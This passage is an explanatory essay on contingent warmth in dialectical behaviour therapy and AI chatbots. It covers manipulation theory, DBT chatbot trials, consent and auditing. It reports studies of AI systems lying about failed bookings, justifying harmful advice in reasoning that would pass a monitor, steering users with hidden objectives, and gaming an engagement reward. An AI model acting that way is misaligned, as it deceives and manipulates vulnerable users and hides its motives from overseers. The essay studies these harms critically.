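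Fixes had mixed results. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of their trips. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who checked that reasoning for bad motives might miss the problem, because the reasoning can sound like a therapist's.

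Tests on simulated users can't show how often this happens to real ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Meta optimized for real people's engagement. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

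Nie and colleagues decided against training the model directly on thumbs up or on whether users kept chatting. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, and rarely after a clarifying question. A chatbot trained that way would ask fewer questions, which make up most of a chain analysis. The company used these signals only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on paid annotators' preferences.

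Real engagement still fell with version 12, even though Meta's reward model rated its replies above the previous version's about 70% of the time. Meta then aimed to keep that figure below 65%. This protects against one way of gaming the score, but the goal was still engagement. The week-long tests did not measure whether users got along better with other people.

Even a developer who cares about outcomes may mistake politeness for success. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that did shopping tasks and learned each night from an automatic judge's assessment of simulated customers' reactions. When one customer asked for size 6.5 loafers for under $60, the model bought nothing, but the customer thanked it warmly and left. In three of five runs, the judge counted between one and three such exchanges as successes on the first night. Performance in those runs fell to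 almost nothing the next day and never recovered. Someone using a coaching app who says "Thanks, that's really helpful" and closes it may also have given up.

### DBT chatbots that researchers have tested

Linehan helped build an early DBT chatbot. In *Pocket Skills*, Schroeder, Wilks and colleagues (2018) tested a phone app in which "eMarsha", a scripted character with Linehan's picture, teaches skills. Users earned points, a contingent but arbitrary reward, for practicing a skill or filling in the daily record, and could spend them on meditations Linehan had recorded.

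Over four weeks, 73 people who were already in therapy became less depressed and anxious and used more DBT skills. By the researchers' criteria, 22% recovered from depression and 42% from anxiety. The study had no control group, so the participants' existing therapy or the passage of time could explain the changes. People who practiced more improved faster on depression, but getting better may also make practice easier. One participant said of the daily text messages, "It really helped to know someone was there." Eight others could not bond with eMarsha, and 15 missed having someone to ask.

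In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Efficacy of a Self-Guided Internet-Delivered Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, Daros, Guimond and colleagues (2024) put a later version to a tougher test. They gave it to 72 adults with alcohol or drug problems, some immediately and others after four weeks. At four weeks, the group that started immediately did no better on substance dependence, the main outcome, but was less depressed and anxious. At 12 weeks it was also drinking less and using fewer drugs, though by then both groups had the app. Only half of those who started were still using the app after four weeks.

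Daros and colleagues also mention a large trial in which online training in four DBT skills raised the risk of self-harm among people with suicidal thoughts. Problems with how the program was carried out may partly explain the result, but it is still a good reason not to assume that teaching a useful skill through software is harmless.

Chatbots based on other therapies have had some success. Woebot, which uses cognitive behavioral therapy, reduced depression more than a self-help e-book over two weeks (d = 0.44), according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, which writes its own replies, with 210 adults (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports that users'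 symptoms improved significantly and that they trusted Therabot about as much as a professional. Neither trial varied the chatbot's warmth, so they can't show whether contingent warmth would add anything.

Glow is the closest attempt to automate DBT's investigation of what led to a behavior. It uses generative AI to conduct this chain analysis and then suggest skills. In *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 28 people at risk from drug use or HIV, and six clinic staff, include risky remarks in their conversations with it. The part that suggested skills handled 19 of 21 remarks well, but the part that did the chain analysis handled only 8 of 18 well. When one person asked whether to keep drinking until he relaxed, Glow answered that the thought "makes sense when you're feeling anxious", whereas a DBT therapist would validate the anxiety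 but question the drinking.

Wang and colleagues call this an "empathy trap". The skills part probably did better because it already had the finished chain analysis. When someone asked why he shouldn't keep using, it reminded him that his bad feelings had come back stronger last time. Glow also made 27 mistakes when describing DBT skills, mostly leaving out or garbling steps. The percentages are rough because the researchers had no standard criteria for a good reply, and people testing a chatbot may not talk as they would in real distress.

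### Failures to expect

Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, interviewed 17 Swedish psychologists who practice DBT. The psychologists liked the idea of a helper that is always calm and available, but doubted whether it could tell when validation helps a client change and when it only helps the client avoid something. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports similar findings for a cognitive behavioral chatbot, which was better than human practitioners at empathy and validation but had trouble identifying people's key beliefs and adapting to the individual.

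Because a chatbot can keep every message, it could detect some patterns sooner than a therapist working from notes. For example, months of records might show that Ruth says "I can't do this" whenever a conversation turns to her mother, and cheers up once the subject changes. But the chatbot has no record of what Ruth doesn't type, such as whether she is crying or whether her mother is in the room.

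Users can also learn to please the chatbot. Adam might go from writing calm drafts in two sessions out of ten to nine out of ten, yet insult his brother as often as before. The warmth would then have reinforced only the writing of drafts, and Adam could ask a different chatbot to write them. A developer who looked only at the chat logs would see excellent progress, so progress has to be measured outside the chat.

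When the chatbot stops responding sympathetically to Adam's rants, he may have an extinction burst. A chatbot that withholds warmth may then miss a real emergency, and one that responds warmly to every alarming message may get more of them. Therapists face the same dilemma, but they can arrange for someone to see the client, whereas Adam has only the chatbot at three in the morning. A cautious developer would use extinction only for minor habits in low-risk users, and would have clinicians on call.

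Adam can also open another app and get sympathy there. If he does this after one rant in three, the sympathy reinforces his ranting intermittently, and the habit could last longer than if the coaching chatbot had never changed.

Finally, a chatbot repeats its mistakes across many users. Suppose a therapist with 20 clients hears "I can't do this" from each of them once a month and misjudges it 5% of the time. She makes one such mistake a month, while a chatbot with 10 million users makes 500,000 at the same rates. Her mistakes probably differ from those of other therapists, but the chatbot might misjudge nearly everyone who talks like Owen, for whom the sentence is an honest admission. If such people are only 2% of users, the average results could still look good.

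The developer can correct a shared mistake for everyone at once, which no group of therapists could do. But the correction also changes how the chatbot responds to people who were used to its old responses. Fabes and colleagues point out that a model update can change how the relationship feels to users who don't know it happened. If an update makes the chatbot less enthusiastic about calm requests, Adam may think he has started asking badly.

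## When shaping by warmth is manipulation

Rogers and Skinner debated in Chicago in September 1956 whether psychologists should use their knowledge to control people (*Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*, 1956). Dooley points out in *Kuhn and Psychology* that neither doubted psychologists could.

Skinner thought that everybody controls other people and is controlled by them. To him, coercion and persuasion differed only in how well they work and how noticeable they are. He thought most people condemn coercion but approve of persuasion and other gentle techniques because these preserve an illusion of choice.

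Rogers replied that a science can find the best means to an end but can't choose the end. He also said that, in his experience as a therapist, clients became submissive and rigid when therapists controlled them, and more open and creative when therapists did not. Skinner answered that a therapist who gives up control only hands it to other forces in the client's life. In a later book, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 11*, he said that nobody can help a person without exerting some control.

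Dooley thinks Rogers and Skinner talked past each other because each judged the evidence by his own standards. Skinner was closer to right on the facts, since Truax later found that even Rogers's warmth varied with what his client said. But Rogers's point about ends still holds, because the fact that all therapists influence their clients doesn't settle who should decide what the influence is for.

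### The argument that influence is unavoidable

Koerner's defense of contingency management resembles Skinner's. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone responds contingently to everyone else, all the time.
2. A therapist's responses therefore make a client's behavior more or less likely, whether or not either of them notices.
3. A therapist who ignores this will tend to respond in whatever way eases her own discomfort.
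4. A therapist who attends to it can use her responses to help the client.
5. So responding contingently on purpose, for the client's benefit, is no worse than doing it unawares, and is usually better.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a therapist could falsify it only by keeping ΔP at zero for everything a client might do. The second is less certain. A response changes behavior only if it is a reinforcer, and there is little evidence that a therapist's warmth is one. This is a problem for the defense, because using warmth on purpose is harmless but pointless if it hardly changes anyone, and it needs more justification the better it works. Skinner noticed this too. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*, he says people seldom ask what right therapists have to control their clients, partly because therapists haven't shown any threatening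 power.

Nina's therapist illustrates the third premise. According to her phone log, the probability of a same-evening call was 1.0 when Nina threatened to quit and 0.1 when Nina asked calmly, so ΔP was 0.9. Nobody had planned this contingency, but it was stronger than most therapists could create deliberately.

The problem is the last step, from "unavoidable" to "permissible when deliberate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers the same step in arguments about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. According to one such argument, a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it might as well be fruit. In the entry's counterexample, a man called Jones is going to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just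 as it closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

The comparison is a little unfair to DBT, because Jones means harm and a therapist doesn't. Suppose instead that Jones thinks a stranger could use some exercise, and bumps him out one stop early. The walk may do the man good, but it still wasn't Jones's decision to make, and he could have spoken to the man instead.

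But Jones can also keep his elbows in, whereas a therapist has no neutral way to respond to a threat. Calling at once may reinforce it, and waiting is also a response. Once she has seen the phone log, carrying on as before is a choice with foreseeable results. So Koerner is right that influencing a client can't be wrong in itself. But the therapist can't use this argument to excuse anything she could have avoided, such as keeping the method secret, working towards a goal the client never accepted, or making her coolness hard to bear.

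Developers are in a similar position. The models that Peterson tested praised some plans more than others, though nobody seems to have decided which. Some pattern is inevitable, so a developer has good reason to find out what it is, but that doesn't justify making praise depend on whether a user renews a subscription.

### Whether benefit settles it

Koerner's conclusion also relies on the client's benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He probably did the right thing on balance, but benefit can't be all that matters, because it would still have been better to help her without manipulation if he could.

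Philosophers call an act like Irving's pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a reason against it even when other reasons outweigh that one. According to Massimo Renzo, the act is wrong in this sense because Irving makes Tonya's happiness his goal but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

Some philosophers find this too strict. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is benign or even valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities to ease a conversation as manipulation, but sees nothing bad in it. They seem right about small favors between equals. Two people who are courting manipulate each other, and either can walk away. A client can't leave her therapist so easily, and she isn't usually trying to shape the therapist in return.

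The benefit also has to be real. DBT helps many people, but no trial has isolated the effect of making warmth contingent on the client's behavior, so a therapist who defends contingent warmth by its results is partly guessing.

### Five accounts of manipulation

The old idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason is a poor test of whether DBT's use of warmth is manipulative. Its stock examples are hypnosis, subliminal advertising and behavioral conditioning, and DBT uses conditioning. But the examples assume that conditioning works without people's awareness, and in at least one careful experiment on verbal conditioning, only people who had noticed what the approval was for changed what they said. Taken literally, the idea also leaves out guilt trips and flattery, which work on people who are thinking. If we broaden it to cover every influence that isn't an argument, dressing up for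 a job interview counts as manipulation.

A better version is that manipulators interfere with how well people respond to their own reasons. Natural reinforcement matters here because it can teach people something true. When Nina's therapist helps after a calm request, Nina learns that calm requests tend to work, which is true if other people also tend to respond well to them. If nobody else ever will, the lesson holds only in her therapist's office. It is harder to decide which reasons count. Nina has a reason to ask calmly, but she has also had a reason to make threats, because they have worked for years.

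On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or undeserved guilt. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. It fits Iago, who makes Othello jealous without cause. It fits much less well when a teenager nags for a phone until a parent gives in, because the parent may have no false beliefs. Philosophers also disagree about whether the mental state must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. The second version may not apply to software, which may not have opinions.

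A DBT therapist's use of warmth looks most like manipulation when manipulation is understood as a form of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it anyway, to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation because refusing was possible but awkward. A DBT therapist could put the same pressure on a client to fill in the daily record.

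Pressure alone can't explain manipulation, since people can manipulate others by lying without pressuring them. Pressure can also be too slight to count as manipulation. Most people would go to a friend's wedding partly because the friend would be hurt if they didn't, and nobody calls the invitation manipulative. Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a weakness that the manipulator thinks will stop the person from resisting. By that standard, a therapist should worry much more about withdrawing warmth from a client who is terrified of being abandoned than from one who would find the withdrawal mildly irritating.

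Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk grants that this definition neatly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open, but gives several examples of manipulation that nobody hides. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. In another, a man openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that he will get a promotion instead of her.

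Klenk's further objection doesn't depend on examples. If manipulation had to stay hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it. Whether a car salesman manipulates a customer would depend on how alert the customer is, and a customer who could have noticed would be partly to blame. Klenk expects this view to lead to bad policy, because teaching the public to be vigilant is easier than restraining companies.

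In Klenk's own account, manipulation is indifference to reasons. The manipulator wants you to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it shows you any reasons for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word misleadingly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan carefully. On this account, it is useful to ask a therapist whether they would have responded the same way if the response had shown the client nothing about why the behavior is a good idea.

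Many parents manipulate their children by Klenk's definition. A father who cheers when his two-year-old eats a carrot is not trying to show the child what is good about carrots. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible, since he doesn't use the word as a criticism. This makes his account consistent but less helpful, because we still need another way to tell when manipulation is wrong.

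### Criteria for AI systems

An earlier paper by Carroll and others, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), breaks the question into four parts:

- Incentive: does the behavior increase the system's reward during training?
- Intent: does the system act as if it were planning how the behavior will affect some objective?
- Covertness: is the person unaware of the influence?
- Harm: does the influence leave the person worse off?

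A system can have an incentive without acting on it. For example, a recommender system gets more engagement if its users become more predictable, but it may never learn how to make them more predictable.

Intent is the difficult one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that intent doesn't require humanlike reasoning, and uses it to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. But some systematic patterns arise without anyone planning them. Suppose a company's software tests two replies to "goodnight" on 100,000 people each. People send an average of 0.4 more messages after the curt reply, so the software keeps it. No employee has read either reply, and the software only compared two averages.

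Clinicians often describe patients with borderline personality disorder as manipulative. Nina's threats did get her long, kind phone calls, but reinforcement can produce that pattern without her planning it. A trained model's habits can arise in much the same way. Some philosophers would still call both Nina's behavior and the model's manipulative. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant gifts make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she never consciously intends this.

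DBT therapists have a practical reason not to call a client manipulative, because the word suggests a scheme and discourages them from looking for the function of the behavior. A company deserves less benefit of the doubt, because it can test what its model does to people and profits if the model keeps them talking. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to an AI system, including from its designers' intentions or its foreseeable effects. Attributing intent from foreseeable effects works much like negligence, so a developer would be answerable for harm it should have expected.

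Developers can also intend the goal without choosing the tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a study by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. *DISARM-ing* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition is easy to test in an experiment, but it excludes manipulation done openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* instead treats covertness as an imperfect proxy, because more covertness usually but not always means more manipulation.

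### Six cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on cases that differ by as little as possible:

1. Nina has agreed to work on making fewer threats. Her therapist explains that she will answer calm requests warmly and keep her replies to threats brief, and then does so.
2. The therapist responds in exactly the same way but never explains it.
3. Software takes the place of the therapist in case 1. Adam wants to stop insulting his brother, and his coaching app has told him that it will be warmer when he asks for things calmly.
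4. As in case 3, except that the developer chose the goal. Adam's assistant is warmer when he mentions getting up early, which he never asked for help with. The settings page says so.
5. As in case 4, except that the goal serves the company. Adam's companion app is affectionate until he says goodnight and then turns curt, so that he will stay. The help page admits it.
6. As in case 5, except that nobody designed the pattern. The model learned it in training, because people chatted for longer when it turned curt. Since nobody at the company has noticed, the help page doesn't mention it.

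Each cell gives the answer to whether the case is manipulation on that account.

| Case | Subverting reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Therapist who explains | No | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| 2. Therapist who doesn't | Probably not | If she lets Nina misread her coolness | Perhaps | Yes, unless Nina could easily spot the pattern | Depends on why she chose the method |
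| 3. App with Adam's goal | No | No | Hardly | No | Depends on the design |
| 4. Assistant with the developer's goal | If early rising is wrong for Adam | If he takes the praise for impartial advice | Hardly | No | Probably |
| 5. Companion that turns curt | Yes | If he feels guilty for no reason | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. The same, undesigned | Only if intention isn't needed | Only if intention isn't needed | Yes, unless pressure has to be deliberate | Only if he couldn't easily notice | Yes |

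In the two therapist cases, the explanation affects whether the influence counts as hidden, and it can also keep Nina from wrongly concluding that her therapist has had enough of her. A therapist who sees that Nina believes this and doesn't correct it because it makes her behave better has gone from omitting an explanation to tricking her.

However, the explanation doesn't reduce pressure, and it can add to it. "When you shout, I'll go quiet" is honest, but some clients will hear it as a threat. A client can know the 24-hour rule by heart and still feel that the team is using her need for them against her. Better information would not have answered Bea's complaint about being "blackmailed" with rewards. A smaller loss of warmth does reduce pressure, which is another reason for a therapist to limit how cool she gets and for how long.

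The therapist who doesn't explain could still pass Klenk's test. She might answer calm requests quickly because she wants Nina to see that they work, and not think to describe the plan. Another therapist might do the same because it cuts down on phone calls. Their clients would see identical behavior, so the test is hard to apply from outside.

Klenk's account also has the least comfortable implication for the coaching app, even though Adam chose the goal and knows how the app works. Suppose the developer tries two versions. One says, "That's clear, and he can answer it with a yes or no," and the other says, "Amazing!!" If "Amazing!!" produces more calm drafts and the developer keeps it for that reason alone, Klenk would call the app manipulative. That seems a mild offense, since Adam asked for this result. But the first version is still better, because Adam could use its explanation when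 he talks to his brother without the app.

The coaching app and the assistant differ in who chose the goal. This was Rogers's main concern, but none of the five definitions includes it. If Adam works nights, praise for early rising pushes him towards a habit that is bad for him, and he may not notice because each remark is so slight. If he works days, he might benefit, but he still didn't ask for it. Patricia Greenspan's view, that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship, explains the complaint better than most of the definitions, because Adam took on the assistant to deal with his email and that arrangement doesn't cover his bedtime.

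Everyday assistants may also respond warmly to habits that no one, including the developer, chose to encourage, as Peterson's models did. Users would have much the same complaint, but no one could list those habits on a settings page until someone had measured them.

The companion is the case where the hidden-influence test disagrees with nearly all the others. Adam can see the coldness, and the help page explains it, so he isn't manipulated on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. Yet turning cold to stop someone from leaving closely resembles the encyclopedia's examples of manipulation, which include threats to withdraw friendship, sulk or become unpleasant. In the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who kept writing after a pleading reply repeated that they were leaving, so they had evidently noticed the pressure to stay. A rule that banned only hidden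 influence would let a company keep this companion as long as it published the help page.

Carroll's four criteria fit the companion better because covertness is only one of them. The company behind the companion has an incentive and an intention, and if Adam loses sleep, he suffers some harm. But the company behind the coaching app also has both an incentive and an intention, so those two can't be enough to make something manipulation. The difference is that the coaching app helps Adam do what he set out to do, while the companion gets in his way.

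Adam loses just as much sleep in case 6, where no one designed the pattern. Anyone who holds that manipulation needs an intention has to say that he was manipulated in case 5 but not in case 6, although no one could tell the two apart from his side of the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some ways to avoid this result: dropping the requirement of intention, saying that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or tracing the fault to a designer who didn't take enough care. The last is the most useful because it identifies somebody who can fix the problem. It also explains when the manipulation begins. A developer who couldn't have known about the pattern has done nothing manipulative yet, but one who finds it, sees how it affects engagement and leaves it in place has turned case 6 into case 5.

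The word "manipulation" can still be useful despite this disagreement. Cohen argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that make a case more or less typical. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. For contingent warmth, this works better than looking for the right definition. For example, a therapist may press too hard even though she has explained her method. The complaint about an AI assistant may instead be that it is trying to change something about the user that is none of its business, even if it applies little pressure.

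### Warmth that nobody feels

A therapist who leans in and smiles after a client makes a calm request is usually pleased, but an AI that writes "I'm so proud of you!" may feel nothing. Whether any AI system has feelings is an open question, and the message to Adam isn't evidence of pride, because the AI would write it whether or not it felt any.

Some accounts of honest persuasion rule out feigned warmth. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that in ideal democratic debate, nobody should appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A politician who stirs up anger without feeling it breaks this rule. So would a therapist who fakes delight or a chatbot that expresses delight without feeling it. The standard is demanding even for people, since a therapist who has heard many calm requests that day may smile at the next one mostly because she knows she should.

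A warm response can carry at least three messages: the behavior was a good idea, other people will probably like it too, and the one responding is glad. The first two can be true even if nobody feels anything. If the app tells Adam that his brother is likely to respond better to his new draft, the only question is whether that prediction is right. "I'm so proud of you!" mostly carries the third message, which may be false.

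A false claim to have feelings matters more when the influence depends on the user believing it. When an AI approves of a user's conduct, the influence may not depend on that belief. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval made people feel equally in the right whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, so a developer might lose little of the effect by leaving out the AI's claim to be proud. But when a companion tells Adam it will be lonely tonight, its loneliness is his only reason to stay up. If it isn't lonely, the claim is a trick, even if the company has disclosed everything else.

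Telling users that an AI has no feelings may correct their beliefs without weakening the effect of its warmth, since people respond socially to computers while denying that they do. Klenk makes a similar point about advertising. A woman who works in online marketing sees advertisements for baby products as she turns thirty, knows exactly how they reached her, and still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. A chatbot's "Great question!" may be becoming a convention that people accept knowing nobody feels it, as they do with greeting cards and acting, but these examples make that a weaker defense than it seems.

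Sincerity doesn't prevent manipulation either. The father who talked his daughter out of New York may have been truly frightened for her. A therapist's real disappointment can put more pressure on a client than feigned disappointment would, because it is more convincing. Adam might find a chatbot's coolness easier to ignore than a person's, which would make the chatbot gentler but less useful as practice for dealing with his brother.

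Feigned warmth does the most damage to noncontingent regard, which Koerner puts first and which is supposed to make contingent warmth acceptable in DBT. A human therapist's regard and the client's sense of it usually go together, at least over months. A chatbot can make a user feel regarded on the first evening, even if its warmth is feigned. Adam would feel that the app was on his side, and its shifts in tone wouldn't feel manipulative to him, whoever had set its goals.

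Part of regard is a commitment, such as keeping to Adam's goals whatever he writes. A developer can still make that commitment, and Adam or an outsider can check whether the company keeps it. To express warmth, the app could reply, "That's a clear request, and it's what you said you wanted to practice," which is friendly and doesn't depend on anyone being proud.

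## Consent, disclosure and oversight

Adam's coaching app and the companion that turns curt at bedtime could run on the same model, so he needs a way to tell which kind of app he has. DBT clients have several protections against a therapist who misuses her warmth, but each has weaknesses that could carry over to an app.

### Agreement before treatment

Before DBT begins, the therapist explains how it works and asks the client to commit to it, a stage called orientation. Miller, Rathus and Linehan (2007), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy with Suicidal Adolescents*, follow a 15-year-old called Jessica through it. Her therapist asks what she wants from life, and she mentions finishing high school, singing in a band and having children. The therapist links her problems to those goals, draws the ranking of targets as a pyramid, and tells her that the program lasts 16 weeks. They also arrange a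 practice phone call for a quiet evening, so she knows how to get coaching before she needs it.

The therapist also makes promises, which might include giving the best treatment she can, improving her skills if necessary, and taking part in the weekly team meeting. Koerner thinks a written contract is unimportant as long as both people commit out loud.

Orientation protects clients from being shaped towards a goal they never accepted, and makes them less likely to mistake coolness for rejection. But the therapist has a lot of influence over whether they agree. For example, one client, Jessica, was reluctant to give up self-harm because it eased her anxiety. The therapist acknowledged this, then pointed out that self-harm could get in the way of cheerleading and asked whether she felt ashamed afterward. She did, and said she knew she had to work on it but was scared.

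That was gentle, but Koerner also lists commitment techniques that salespeople use. With "foot in the door", the therapist gets a small promise and then asks for a bigger one. With "door in the face", she asks for too much and then settles for less. She can also play devil's advocate, arguing against joining so that the client argues for it. The list also includes shaping, so the therapist may start shaping the client's behavior before the client has agreed to it.

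Therapists have a serious reason to press clients to commit. Miller and colleagues cite research in which up to 77% of suicidal adolescents missed their follow-up appointments or dropped out early. Still, a commitment that took a lot of persuasion is a weak justification for anything the client later finds painful. Koerner has therapists re-explain the treatment throughout its course, which gives clients more chances to object.

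Some clients can't refuse treatment. For teenagers in locked units, Miller and colleagues suggest telling them that they can either stay in their rooms and be miserable, or take part and work out how to build a life outside. This may give them some sense of control, but it doesn't meet Koerner's requirement that clients be able to choose something other than DBT. Staff in these units should be especially reluctant to use coolness, because the teenagers can't go anywhere else.

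An app could copy the good parts of orientation. It could ask Adam what he wants to change, show him an enthusiastic reply and a plain one, and then ask, "What will I do if you send me a rant?" If he can answer, he probably understands more than he would from clicking "I agree". The agreement could expire after eight weeks unless he renews it.

Adam should also be able to revoke the goal at any time, even late at night when he is angry. A therapist would want to discuss that decision first, but the app should let him switch the feature off immediately, because he can switch it back on the next morning if that was a mistake. The app should be equally friendly whether he switches the feature on or off, so that the company doesn't use warmth to get his consent to the use of warmth.

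### Discussing it openly

Therapist and client can also talk about how they reinforce each other. Suppose Nina's therapist shows her the phone log, in which the therapist called promptly after Nina's threats but didn't respond to most of her calm requests. "Look what I've been teaching you," the therapist says. "When you're short with me, I don't text for days, and then you're lovely at the next session," Nina replies, describing a pattern the therapist hadn't noticed.

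This kind of conversation exposes patterns that neither person intended and lets the client correct a wrong guess. It fails if Nina has learned to agree with whatever the therapist suggests, so the therapist has to be at least as pleased when she says "No, that's not why I did it" as when she agrees.

DBT therapists also agree to assume that clients can't fail in DBT. Koerner compares this to chemotherapy, where nobody blames a patient who dies. If treatment fails, either the practitioner didn't follow the protocol or the treatment wasn't good enough. This assumption makes it easier for a client to say that the therapist's coolness isn't helping. By the same rule, if Adam is still insulting his brother after eight weeks, the app shouldn't imply that he didn't try hard enough.

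The app's settings page could state, "I'll be more enthusiastic when you ask for something calmly, because you asked me to help with that." Adam could also tap a short reply to see why it was short. The explanation should come from a stored record of how the software classified his message and which rule it applied, because one the model makes up afterward may be plausible but wrong. If Adam can see the actual reason, he can correct mistakes, such as when the software classified his message as a rant but he was quoting someone else.

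If the company trains the app on Adam's ratings, he is reinforcing it too. The same page could show him the message "You gave a thumbs up to 14 of the 15 replies that took your side," which he might find more useful than the praise.

### The team and its counterparts

The weekly consultation team checks the therapist. Therapists commit to the team's rules before they join, much as clients commit to treatment, and Jessica's therapist tells her about the team in their early sessions. This check is limited because the team relies on the therapist's own account and all its members practice DBT. If Sophie complains that the 24-hour rule made her worse, her complaint goes to people who enforce the rule, so she also needs someone outside the program to complain to.

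An auditor of a chatbot could see far more than a team does, because the company can keep every message. For example, the auditor could calculate the contingency, ΔP, both for the behavior that the company says it encourages and for others that it might secretly want to encourage. Here are some invented results:

| What the user did | Warm replies after it | Warm replies otherwise | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
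| Asked for something calmly | 850 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Mentioned canceling the subscription | 640 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.04 |

The company told Adam about the contingency for calm requests. The one for canceling could be a hidden attempt to keep customers, or it could be chance. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04,

which is as large as the difference itself. With 10,000 replies of each kind, the margin would shrink to about 0.013, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

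The auditor can also run the same conversation twice and change only the last message, which is impossible with a therapist. If replies are reliably warmer when that message mentions canceling, the message caused the difference, whereas ΔP usually shows only an association.

An audit like this could still miss a lot. The company's classifier may be wrong about what counts as calm, so the auditor has to label a sample of messages independently. The logs also don't show whether the brothers get on any better. And they contain many private remarks about people like Adam's brother, who never agreed to let anyone read them.

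A clinician in charge could investigate that, but not for everyone. Suppose 10,000 users each have three conversations a week. Reading them all at two minutes per conversation would take 1,000 hours, so a clinician with 20 hours a week could read 2% of them. She could also set the rules, deal with the conversations that the software flags, and switch the feature off if it does harm. But she would not know Adam the way a therapist knows a client. A company that advertises "clinical oversight" should tell users how much of it they get.

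### Ethics codes and the freedom to leave

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain the nature and expected course of therapy early on. If a technique isn't well established, they also have to explain its risks and the alternatives. They have to end therapy that is harming the client or unlikely to help. DBT as a whole is well established, but contingent warmth on its own is not, and a careful therapist would tell clients so.

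Ethics codes are enforced mostly through complaints. A client who thinks she deserved her therapist's coolness is unlikely to complain, and one who does complain will find it hard to prove what the therapist's tone was months earlier. Chatbot developers generally don't need a professional license, so the threat of losing one doesn't restrain them. A company could partly make up for this by naming a licensed clinician who is accountable for how its chatbot treats people.

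Clients can also protect themselves by leaving, but this works badly for those who have no other source of care or are so attached to the therapist that leaving feels impossible. Leaving an app is easier, provided the app says goodbye without urging the user to stay, cancels the payments and deletes the data.

But making it easy to quit can hide harm. If 1,000 people start using the coaching app and the 200 who get worse all quit, the company's chart of its remaining users will show no one getting worse. The company should ask the people who leave how they are doing.

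### Whether disclosure would destroy the effect

A developer might object that praise stops working once people know it is planned. Compliments from friends would certainly be worth less if the person receiving them could control when and how they were given.

The available evidence mostly suggests that reinforcement still works when people are told about it. Addiction clinics often tell patients exactly what earns a voucher, and vouchers still work. In verbal conditioning, noticing the link between a response and its reward seems to help, and may even be necessary. But praise, unlike money, may lose its value when people know its purpose. Some people also dislike being managed and will do the opposite of what is rewarded.

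The effect of disclosure probably depends on why the warmth works. If it works by showing Adam that a draft was clear, disclosure should make that lesson easier to learn, but if it works because he thinks someone is delighted with him, disclosure may spoil the effect. A company could test this by telling a random subset of consenting volunteers which of their habits the app was responding to, then comparing how the two groups behave outside the app.

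Suppose undisclosed praise increases calm requests by 20 percentage points. When the praise is disclosed, only 80% of users agree to it, and their calm requests increase by 15 points. The average gain across all users is 0.8 × 15 = 12 points. Disclosure and consent therefore reduce the gain by eight points, and users who refuse account for half of that (0.2 × 20 = 4). A company shouldn't count those four points as a loss, since it had no right to influence those users without their consent.

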